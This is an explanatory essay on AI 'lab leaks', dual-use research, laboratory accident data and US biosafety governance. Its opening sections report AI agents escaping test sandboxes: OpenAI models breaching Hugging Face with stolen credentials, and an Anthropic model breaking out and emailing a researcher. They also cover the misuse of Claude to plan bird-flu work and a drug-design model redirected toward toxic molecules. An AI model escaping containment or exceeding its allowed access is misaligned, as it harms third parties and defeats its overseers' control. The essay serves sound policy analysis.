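# Lab leaks, illegal research and the governance of dual-use AI work

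## What counts as a lab leak in AI, and what is dual-use research?

In biology, a lab leak is the escape of a virus, bacterium or toxin from a laboratory. Since July 2026, reporters and commentators have also used the phrase for AI. On 21 July, OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed-off computer system and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Two days later, CNN reporter Gold wrote in *What went wrong* that biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses work under strict regulations against escape, but that no such rules exist for AI agents.

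That is a little too strong as a description of AI law in general, because some US states have laws on advanced AI that require companies to report certain serious events. It is a fair starting point for discussing containment, meaning the barriers that keep a hazard where people study it. But to use the comparison, we have to know what corresponds to the virus, and in AI there are several candidates.

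### The basic terms

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and an AI developer is a company or institute that trains models.

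An agent is a model with tools. Besides answering questions, it can run code, use the internet and choose its next step towards a goal that someone has set. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computer system closed off from the rest of the world, though the isolation is rarely perfect. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, described a sandbox that an OpenAI model had escaped. The sandbox's only connection to the open internet was an internal service for fetching software packages. Gold adds that companies often remove a model's safeguards inside the sandbox because they want to measure everything it can do. During such a test, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, the model is therefore at its least restrained when only the sandbox contains it.

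Biologists separate two jobs that AI companies tend to group together as "security". Biosafety protects people from germs that escape by accident, while biosecurity protects germs from people who would steal or misuse them. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* includes technology and information in biosecurity along with biological material, from collection and transport through to storage and experiment. In AI, keeping an agent inside its sandbox is close to biosafety and protecting the weights from theft is close to biosecurity, and a developer could be good at one but bad at the other.

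### What dual use means

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, gave the standard example in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), saying that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or vaccine. Likewise, in cybersecurity, someone who can find an unknown flaw in software can repair it or use it to break in, so a test of how well a model finds flaws measures a skill useful for both defense and attack.

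That definition covers a great deal of ordinary science, which makes the term "dual-use" nearly useless for deciding what to restrict. Policymakers therefore use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. A paper on the US National Academies' website, quoting the US government's 2012 definition, describes it as the subset of research most likely to help someone acquire or use biological weapons. WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* is broader, covering inadvertent as well as deliberate misuse, and engineering and information technology as well as biology.

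The American rules changed on 20 July 2026, one day before OpenAI's disclosure. The US Government, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), defined dangerous gain-of-function research, a category that it took over from an earlier presidential order, Executive Order 14292. The order's suspension of federally funded work that might fall into the category stays in force until agencies have put the new policy into practice. ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, explains in its notice of the same title (2026) that the policy replaces the 2024 one on dual-use research of concern. The definition has two parts, and work must meet both. The research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

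- making a biological agent's effects more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible
- recreating an agent that has died out or that people have eradicated

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". That second condition leaves a lot to judgement. Under the policy, reviewers are expected to weigh those consequences against the possible contribution to medicines.

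AI is a borderline case under this definition. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it uses a model to design a new form of biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes a plan to make the agent.

### What can get out

A model can leak as a copied file. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that because anyone can duplicate an AI by copy and paste, a leak or a hack could quickly spread it beyond its developer's control. If an intruder downloaded the weights of an unreleased model and posted them on a file-sharing site, the developer would still have its own copy, so nothing would look missing, and it could not recall the other copies.

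An agent can act outside its test environment while its weights stay where they are. Gold gives a small example from earlier in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a model to try to break out of its sandbox. It succeeded, then emailed an Anthropic researcher, which it was not supposed to be able to do. The Hugging Face break-in is another example. In OpenAI's account, commands and stolen credentials crossed the boundary, and there is no mention of the weights being copied. The distinction affects the potential harm because a developer that notices such an agent can in principle switch it off, but can't do the same to a copy of the weights on a stranger's computer.

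Knowledge can leak even when no AI system does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI drug-design system that was rewarded for therapeutic, non-toxic molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier. These were computer designs, still far from being weapons. But even if the researchers had kept the list of molecules secret, readers would have learned the most useful part, that one small change to the reward was enough. Test materials raise a similar problem, because questions that check whether a model knows how to make a weapon can also be used to train a model to make one.

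The last item on the list is a pathogen from a biology laboratory whose work AI made possible. The nearest example so far is harmless to people. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, announced that AI models had helped to compose complete working genomes. Hindustan Times reported in *Silicon meets DNA* that 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Wain-Hobson writes in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, one of his weekly essays on risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, that the team built 285 genomes, so 5.6 per cent of them worked. He wonders whether to count that as a success or as 269 misses. Either way, a biology laboratory can already hold a living virus that a person did not design, and that virus could leak like anything else kept there.

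*The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, in Homeland Security Newswire, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a bioweapons project, obtained biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent, or released one. This finding does not cover the less alarming possibility that a human team works faster or more ambitiously because of AI and then has an ordinary accident.

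### Accident, theft, an insider's decision and lawful release

The same weights file can end up on the public internet in four ways. Someone may release it by accident, an outsider may steal it, or an insider with legitimate access may release it without the employer's approval. The developer may also publish it, as makers of open-weight models do every month, which is not a leak, although the file is just as impossible to recall.

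Not every accident is a leak. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used in training while cleaning up code. The model was supposed to learn to write helpful text, but overnight it produced hateful and sexually explicit text instead. This was a training accident, but their account does not mention a release. Safety engineers use the term "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. They collect near misses because they are far more common than disasters.

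Whether a release is lawful or an insider's decision depends on who had the authority to decide. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team that wants to publish a model with biological capabilities because it would speed up research and perhaps save lives. If many teams have similar models, the team least worried about the risk determines whether one is released, even if all the others would hold theirs back. The release is lawful if the team owns the model, but it is an insider's decision if a company owns the model and the team publishes it without the company's knowledge. The effect on the world is the same in both cases, so the danger of a release should not be judged by its legality.

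Agents don't fit these categories well. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion with stolen credentials, which looks like theft from its side but was an accident in a test from OpenAI's. How serious the accident was depends on what the models had been told to do, because ignoring an explicit limit is a different problem from never having been given one. The newsletter post *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, written the day after the disclosure, sensibly points out that outsiders could not judge this without seeing the instructions.

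### Permitted, unauthorised and illegal research

How something got out is a separate question from whether anyone should have been doing the work. Research is unauthorised if it breaks an institution's rules or lacks its approval, and illegal if it breaks the law. People often confuse unauthorised research with illegal research, and the cases that come up in practice show why they shouldn't.

The July 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but does not make that research a crime. According to its first footnote, stopping all such work in the United States would need further legislation. The policy therefore bars a university scientist on a federal grant from doing an experiment that a private company may still be free to do with its own money. The ban covers only federally funded work that meets the policy's definition, so Wain-Hobson overstates its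 reach in crediting it with prohibiting the step from AI-assisted design to real pathogens.

Whether research is unauthorised also depends on whose rules apply. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, and Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* goes through its biological cases. In one, a researcher outside the US, in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude, used it to plan work on H5 bird flu, including mutations linked to airborne spread between mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts it caught, but it also reported that the researcher was working in a credible institutional setting and that Claude's help was mostly clerical. The work was unauthorised under Anthropic's rules, but the researcher's institute may have approved every step. Whether any law forbade it depends on the country, which the essay does not name.

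The table combines the two questions, with columns describing the research and rows describing the release. Theft is therefore a crime in every column. The example in the first cell matches the Hugging Face case, and the others are invented.

| How it gets out | Permitted research | Unauthorised research | Illegal research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Agents in a company's own test reach the open internet | An engineer skips the review, runs a model with its safeguards off, and it gets online | A pathogen escapes from an unlicensed biology laboratory |
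| Theft | Intruders copy the weights of a model awaiting release | Intruders copy a harmful model that a team trained without approval | A rival group robs a secret weapons project |
| Insider's decision | An employee posts the company's weights online | A researcher publishes a method that internal reviewers had refused to clear | A member of the project passes its methods to outsiders |
| Lawful release | The developer publishes the weights | A scientist publishes work that broke a university rule but no law | Hardly arises |

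Most public argument about AI lab leaks is about the top left cell of the table, where a respectable company has an accident while doing permitted work. "Rogue" or "illegal" research falls on the right-hand side, where the remedies are quite different.

### Where the words came from

The term "gain-of-function" predates both disputes. Al Jazeera's Arabic-language explainer *قنبلة تولسي غابارد.. هل خلقت أمريكا فيروس كورونا ونشرته للعالم؟* defines it as genetic modification that gives an organism new properties or strengthens existing ones, which includes engineering yeast to make insulin. Only a small share of such work is very dangerous. The public controversy began in 2011 and 2012, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin tested whether H5N1 bird flu, which is deadly but spreads poorly between people, could acquire mutations that let it travel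 through the air between mammals. They produced viruses that spread between ferrets.

Hendrycks and colleagues made early use of the term "gain-of-function research" for AI in 2023, three years before newspapers drew the comparison with biology laboratories. They meant deliberately training a system to be harmful in order to understand its limits and risks. They thought this could yield useful insights but might also turn up capabilities much worse than anyone expected, so they wanted strict safety procedures, oversight and care over what researchers share. In the paper's summary they warn that AIs could be "accidentally leaked to the public or stolen by malicious actors", and in the chapter that discusses gain-of-function research they recall the 1979 anthrax release from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people.

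The July incident fits the term "lab leak" reasonably well, but not "gain-of-function". OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, with safeguards removed, to measure abilities that its models already had. Nothing in its account suggests that it had trained them to be dangerous for the purpose of study.

The press adopted laboratory language at once. *OpenAI's Lab Leak* appeared on 22 July. The same day, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) used the biologists' term "containment", and on 23 July Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) described models as "breaking out of the test lab". By August, IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* had attributed the phrase "AI lab leak" to unnamed security researchers. It argued that a pathogen needs a host, a border and time, whereas an agent needs only an open connection.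 The comparison is politically loaded, since for most readers "lab leak" means the bitter and unresolved argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan.

In October 2026, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) satirized the year's AI incidents in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*. She recast each escaped model as a novel virus from "Lab 1" or "Lab 2" and had an imaginary member of the public ask, with growing alarm, whether somebody ought to regulate the labs. She reminds readers that virologists already answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules.

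## How often do biology laboratories leak, and could AI make it more frequent?

Virologists are subject to rules, as Rasmussen pointed out, but microbes have still escaped from biology laboratories. Most of these accidents harmed nobody or made one worker ill. A few started outbreaks, and those did nearly all the damage, so this section begins with them rather than with the averages.

### Escapes that caused outbreaks

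In 1977 an H1N1 influenza strain that had circulated around 1950 came back and infected millions of people. Influenza mutates quickly, so a strain that returns almost unchanged after about 25 years was most likely stored in a freezer. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, consider it nearly certain that people reintroduced the virus, but nobody has established how. The possible explanations are an accident in weapons research, a trial of a live vaccine and a deliberate release. If the vaccine explanation is right, the most widespread "lab leak" on record was not really a laboratory accident. Many people over 20 still had some immunity from strains of the 1940s, which reduced the harm.

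The 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk began when workers at the Soviet weapons facility removed a filter for routine cleaning and, after a miscommunication, nobody put it back correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues put the death toll at 66 or more. Manheim and Lewis put it above 100, relying on a memoir by Ken Alibek, who had run the Soviet programme. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak could not grow much beyond the people exposed to the spores.

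Between August 2003 and April 2004, after the natural epidemic had ended, researchers caught SARS, which spreads between people, in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) attribute all three accidents to procedural errors. The Taiwanese case happened in a facility with the highest of the four biosafety levels. In Singapore and Taiwan, one researcher each fell ill and infected nobody else. In Beijing, two researchers caught the virus and it spread outside the laboratory, killing the mother of one of them. Blacksell and colleagues list 11 cases in the Beijing outbreak, while Manheim and Lewis count the two researchers plus six or 11 people in the community, depending on the source.

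In 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped at Pirbright in southern England. One laboratory there partly disinfected its waste with citric acid, then sent it through ageing pipes for final disinfection. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the pipes, and an independent review concluded that they had very probably leaked. The outbreak led to the slaughter of herds at four sites and restricted British meat exports for several months.

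The largest outbreak since 2000 in Blacksell and colleagues' review came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that was working with a pathogen for a benign purpose, making a vaccine. In 2019, staff there had used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually get from farm animals.

### Counting infections and escapes

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, accident databases and online reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 laboratory-acquired infections from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, 12 of which went beyond the outer containment barrier. Half the infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those came from a single American outbreak in teaching and clinical laboratories. Procedural errors, such as poor handwashing or the wrong protective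 equipment, accounted for 69 per cent of infections.

A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), counted 712 infections in 250 reports for 2000 to 2024, more than twice the earlier total. Three more years of coverage can hardly explain that increase, so much of the difference probably comes from how and where the reviewers looked.

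Manheim and Lewis looked only at pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards, and found 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016. Most were research accidents, but the list also includes deliberate acts, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, so 71 is not a count of leaks. It also includes near misses. In 2004 and 2005 a company sent kits to 2,750 laboratories in the United States and 3,747 elsewhere to test whether they could identify influenza strains. Nobody was infected, but instead of a harmless strain the kits mistakenly contained the one behind the 1957 pandemic, to which younger people had little or no immunity.

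Official figures are more regular. American biology laboratories must register to hold "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, and must report losses and releases. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) received 158 reports of releases, 13 of losses and none of thefts for 2020. One release made a worker ill, and the programme judged that none had put the public at risk. A reported "release" often means only that someone may have had contact with the agent. Manheim and Lewis estimate that about 1 per cent of releases in recent data led to an infection, or one or two infections a year. The programme's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025) reports that incidents that year were few and that none posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture, though the programme is a regulator assessing the system it runs.

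To estimate how many accidents to expect from a given amount of work, we need a denominator, which these counts lack. Canada has one because the law there requires every licensed facility to report exposures. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 confirmed exposure incidents among 1,052 active licences, or 67.5 per 1,000. These incidents affected 132 people but led to only one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. The rate was higher than the 2016–2023 average of 55.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

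Even an infection that spreads to nobody can cause a lot of disruption. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague. According to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, 92 colleagues and other contacts had to take preventive antibiotics. Manheim and Lewis note that someone in the same laboratory caught anthrax two years later.

### How much goes unreported

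People who report a laboratory accident may expect blame, their laboratory may lose funding, and their government may be embarrassed. Few countries require such reports, according to *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House.

Manheim and Lewis describe an anonymous survey of Belgian laboratory staff that found 74 to 95 infections from 2007 to 2012, in addition to the country's three publicly reported ones. Of these, 19 to 26 involved serious pathogens such as tuberculosis, *Brucella* and rabies. On those figures, about one infection in thirty had become public. The ratio may be quite different elsewhere, though Belgium is probably not unusually secretive.

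Many incidents don't appear in medical journals. Manheim and Lewis compared their list of 71 incidents with another team's review of published case investigations, and only three appeared in both. Many of their American cases from 2003 to 2006 came to light only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, asked universities for their records. The United States does a lot of this research and has laws that let outsiders request records about it, so the fact that 238 of Blacksell and colleagues' 309 infections were American doesn't show that American biology laboratories are unusually dangerous.

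Under-reporting is worst for mild infections, which can be mistaken for illnesses caught at home, and for secret weapons programmes. It is less of a problem for big outbreaks, though even their source can remain unknown. The origin of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, is unresolved, and Chatham House (2023) included a laboratory accident among the possibilities.

### From an accident rate to a pandemic risk

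The expected number of outbreaks per year is the number of biology laboratories doing the work, multiplied by how often each has an infection and how likely an infection is to spread outside. People who agree on this formula can still reach very different answers.

The best-known dispute is about the influenza experiments that Fouchier and Kawaoka made famous. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, estimated the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They started from American select-agent records, which showed four infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year) at the second-highest biosafety level, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Allowing for the chance of spread, they put the risk of a pandemic at between 0.01 and 0.1 per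 cent per laboratory-year. Because such a pandemic could kill so many people, the expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these records were of little use for judging the risk at his own facility. They covered other pathogens and laboratories, whereas his team was vaccinated and worked under enhanced containment, with antiviral drugs and quarantine ready in case of an accident. He multiplied the effects of these precautions and concluded that a laboratory infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

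By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the same event would happen about once in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. The two sides differ by a factor of at least three million. Most of that gap comes from two inputs, the infection rate and the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on. The deadliness of the virus affects the expected number of deaths but not how often an outbreak starts.

Fouchier is right that a careful facility should do better than the average, but his number assumes that safeguards fail independently, and in practice they often fail together. At Pirbright, the first disinfection stage was known to be inadequate, and the pipes carrying waste to the second stage leaked. A spotless record couldn't confirm his estimate either. If a facility has worked for 100 years without an infection, we can rule out (with 95 per cent confidence) only rates above about 3 per cent a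 year. Nobody has the data to tell one accident in a million years from one in a billion, so a figure like his reflects confidence in the design.

Canada's one to three infections among 1,052 licences amount to 0.1 to 0.3 per cent per licence, which gives the 0.2 per cent rate some independent support. The check is rough because most Canadian licences cover milder pathogens and a licence is not the same as a laboratory, but it makes 0.2 per cent a sensible number for an example.

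Suppose that 50 biology laboratories each run a 0.2 per cent risk of an infection every year. Over ten years, a single laboratory has about a 2 per cent chance of at least one infection. Fifty laboratories have 500 laboratory-years between them, so the chance of at least one infection among them is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63 per cent. With 100 laboratories, it is about 86 per cent.

Manheim and Lewis quote a speculative estimate, by a writer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a pathogen like avian influenza might have perhaps a 15 per cent chance of starting a pandemic once released into the community. On that estimate, if every infected worker carried the virus outside, the 50 laboratories would have about a 14 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within the decade, and the 100 laboratories about 26 per cent. If each of those 100 also had accidents twice as often, the chance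 would be 45 per cent. These figures assume that every laboratory works on an extremely transmissible virus, which very few do, but they illustrate how modest increases in both the number of laboratories and the accident rate can greatly raise the risk.

### Would AI bring more work and less experience?

Most discussion of AI and biology has been about terrorists. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), the AI policy research organisation GovAI argues that accidents deserve more attention, because AI is likely to make biological work faster and let more people attempt ambitious experiments. Some of them will be what GovAI calls grey-zone actors: poorly funded laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers without biosafety staff. They mean no harm, or at least their intentions are unclear, but they may handle dangerous material without the usual precautions.

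The first half of this argument, that there will be more work, is plausible but hard to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with nearly as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. But people can download a tool without opening a new laboratory. Anthropic's misuse report, which included the bird flu case, is slightly more relevant. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic took its biological cases as evidence that serious research efforts linked to "state actors of concern" evade its access controls, not that a biological threat was imminent. Such groups may do more with AI than they could without it, but that doesn't mean AI is creating new groups.

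Hiring experienced people will not eliminate laboratory accidents. In Canada, 76.5 per cent of the people affected by exposures in 2024 were technicians or technologists, with a median of 8.5 years in laboratory work. Only 10 per cent were students. Experience may still reduce the risk, since technicians handle far more samples than students do, and Tran and colleagues do not give the hours each group worked. Human factors, which include both honest mistakes and shortcuts, contributed to 62 per cent of the incidents.

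### What the novice trial can and cannot show

The most direct test of whether AI lets beginners do the work of virologists is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that model parts of viral reverse genetics, the technique of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

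AI did not help novices finish, though Chan and colleagues note modest gains in how far they got. In a trial of this size, the two percentages amount to about four people against five, and numbers that small are compatible with AI either doubling or halving the success rate. The trial shows fairly clearly that nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, which is evidence against models of that generation being able to replace practical training.

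Earlier studies had mostly looked at planning, not laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed those that compared AI with internet access and found no statistically significant gain from AI. Newer results are less reassuring, at least for tasks done on a computer. In a 2026 study that Chan and colleagues describe, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks as those with only the internet. Another analysis contends that the laboratory trial understates the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. It reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA bought from a supplier. This does not overturn the trial, because a beginner with accurate guidance may still fail in the laboratory, but the models in the trial are now more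 than a year old.

Completion, though, is the wrong measure of accident risk. People who never manage to grow a virus can't leak it, but anyone who gives up halfway, after opening a vial of live culture, has already run much of the risk. Researchers testing GovAI's worry would count spills, skipped steps and contaminated benches, and check whether AI made people more careful or only more confident.

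A trial of GovAI's argument would also recruit different people, because the argument does not depend on complete novices. A small company with trained staff, or a biologist who moves from plant genetics to viruses, already has lab space and a supplier. Chan and colleagues think that users with some university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Junior researchers have already edited genes successfully using CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that plans gene-editing experiments. The existing trial of novices is therefore good evidence against large numbers of amateur virologists appearing in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the people most likely to raise the number of accidents.

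### Robots instead of hands

Automation could reduce the accident rate. Robots can't get needlestick injuries, which caused 7 per cent of the infections and a quarter of the deaths in Blacksell and colleagues' review. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a two-armed robot directed by AI models that grows cells about as well as people do and detects procedural errors as it works. In another experiment, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model.

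Automation could also increase the amount of laboratory work. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues discuss cloud laboratories, whose machines customers rent and operate remotely. They warn that AI models connected to automated laboratories reduce the time, expertise and equipment needed to make a pathogen. A customer who never enters the building is in no danger from a spill there, so has less reason to worry about one.

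Robots also leave other routes of escape open. The leaks at Sverdlovsk, Pirbright and Lanzhou involved failures of a filter, a pipe and a disinfectant, none of which a robot at the bench would have prevented. Machines also need cleaning, which can expose people to microbes. In 2006 a professor at Texas A&M University built a supposedly "foolproof" chamber for experiments with airborne microbes, and a researcher caught *Brucella* while cleaning it. Manheim and Lewis add that the same chamber was involved in exposures at two other universities that year. Robots should reduce infections per experiment, but total infections could still rise if experiments become cheap enough that laboratories run many more of them.

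### The chance that an infection spreads

The third factor depends mostly on the pathogen. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people but did not spread further, while the 1977 influenza spread around the world. AI would do the most damage here if it led laboratories to make or handle more viruses that spread easily between people. For this reason, Pannu and colleagues want developers to test biological models first for abilities that could help create transmissible pathogens.

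So far the evidence for such abilities is limited. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory then confirmed that it worked. The 16 viruses from the Stanford and Arc Institute project infect only bacteria. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models used in that project, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Other researchers later trained it further on 110 of these viruses, and the resulting model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. That is much less than designing a virus that spreads, but it shows that excluding data is a weak safeguard once a model's weights are public. AI may also reduce the damage from an escape, since the same methods help scientists develop vaccines and treatments.

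### GovAI's four proposals

GovAI's first proposal would require biosafety certification, or a similar assurance, before anyone gets managed access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities. This would affect newcomers most, because established institutions generally have biosafety staff. The requirement would not cover open-weight models, and Chan and colleagues report that 61.5 per cent of the biological tools that one assessment classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

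Another proposal is for insurers, grant-makers and investors to take biosafety standards into account. That could work well for start-ups, which need money early, but less well for hobbyists who pay for their own equipment. GovAI also wants containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. These would include stop conditions, which are results or events that require the machines to halt until a person has reviewed the work. The containment standards seem the most clearly useful of the four proposals, because a self-driving laboratory could repeat a mistake so quickly. They would also be cheaper to introduce before many of these laboratories exist.

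The remaining proposal is a central register of accidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, built on existing systems such as the Federal Select Agent Program. It could answer some of the questions the trial leaves open if it recorded how much work people did as well as what went wrong, though it would not prevent accidents by itself. Canada's reporting system shows that this is feasible, and it includes a category for do-it-yourself biologists, though only licensed ones.

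## How is dangerous biological research controlled, and how well has it worked?

Canada licenses most work with human pathogens, but the United States has no such general licence. An American scientist planning a risky experiment instead deals with several overlapping systems. Some are law, others are only conditions of research grants, and the scientist's own employer runs a large part of them.

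### One experiment, from plan to incident report

Suppose a team at an American university wants to know whether H5N1 bird flu could become resistant to a new antiviral drug. The team plans to grow the virus in small doses of the drug and sequence the genomes of whatever survives. It will then engineer the suspected mutations into a fresh copy of the virus to confirm that they cause resistance. Drug developers routinely do this sort of work because doctors need to know how a drug might fail, but it involves deliberately making a dangerous virus harder to treat.

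The lead scientist is the first to assess how dangerous the virus is, what the experiment might do to it and what protection the staff will need. The standard reference is a federal manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*. The manual is advisory, as the US Government Accountability Office points out in its audit *High Risk Research* (2026). It binds a laboratory only where a grant, contract or regulation requires compliance.

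The manual sorts work into four biosafety levels. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical microbes | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ones that rarely harm healthy adults, such as teaching strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and basic good practice at an open bench |
| 2 | Ones that cause moderate illness, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, specific training, and a ventilated cabinet for steps that could create splashes or airborne droplets |
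| 3 | Ones that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and airflow that draws inwards |
| 4 | Ones that are often fatal and have no proven vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, a shower on the way out, and a separate building or isolated zone |

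The H5N1 team would work at biosafety level 3 with extra precautions, such as respirators. The level determines how to contain a virus, but not whether the experiment is worth doing.

Next, the plan goes to the university's institutional biosafety committee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, requires one at every institution it funds for work with engineered genetic material. The committee can demand changes or withhold approval, and NIH officials told GAO that they would not fund a project without its approval. Some members come from outside the institution. Minutes from NIH's own committee (NIH, 2025) list at least two "unaffiliated" members alongside virologists, clinicians and safety officers.

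The committee's authority comes from grant conditions that cover only engineered genetic material. The team therefore needs the committee's approval for the second half of the experiment, in which it builds mutations into the virus. It may not need approval for the first half, in which it grows an unmodified virus with a drug, unless the university has chosen to have its committee review all work with infectious agents. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would close this gap by extending the nearly 50-year-old rules to all biohazards.

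H5N1 is also a select agent, so federal law applies. The university must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together. Everyone with access to the virus must pass a security check, and inspectors visit the laboratory. Deliberately selecting for drug resistance may also make this a "restricted experiment", which needs the programme's explicit approval. These rules apply no matter who pays for the work. Possessing a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

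The next question is whether the results could be too dangerous. For years, a second university committee, the institutional review entity, checked whether a project was dual-use research of concern. Under the US Government policy of July 2026, the test is whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, and the lead scientist must state in writing whether it is or might be. Resistance to treatment is one of the seven listed outcomes, so the H5N1 team could hardly answer with a plain no. The review entity helps the scientist write an analysis of risks and benefits, and a designated university official certifies the application. If NIH is interested in funding the project, a new federal panel reviews it, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation before NIH decides whether to fund it.

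Suppose the grant is awarded and, a year later, a researcher's respirator fails. According to an NIH summary (2026), the university must immediately report even a potential exposure at biosafety level 3 or 4. At level 2, it must report overt exposures immediately and has 30 days to report other significant accidents. The Select Agent Program requires a separate report of any release. If the virus turns out to be more dangerous than expected, and the work may now meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must stop the work immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours.

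### From Asilomar to the ferret experiments

American biologists began regulating themselves through grant conditions in the 1970s. After they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, some of them asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated danger. NIH turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. The participants at Asilomar focused on accidents and largely left biological weapons off the agenda.

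The Select Agent Program grew out of worries about terrorism. In 1996, after a white supremacist had ordered plague bacteria by post, Congress required controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession.

Neither system was much help when Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. NIH had funded both teams, and both had submitted their papers to journals, before a federal advisory board recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Its members feared that a full account would show others how to cause a pandemic. Supporters of publication replied that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for, and that nobody had a workable way to share the details with only the people who needed them.

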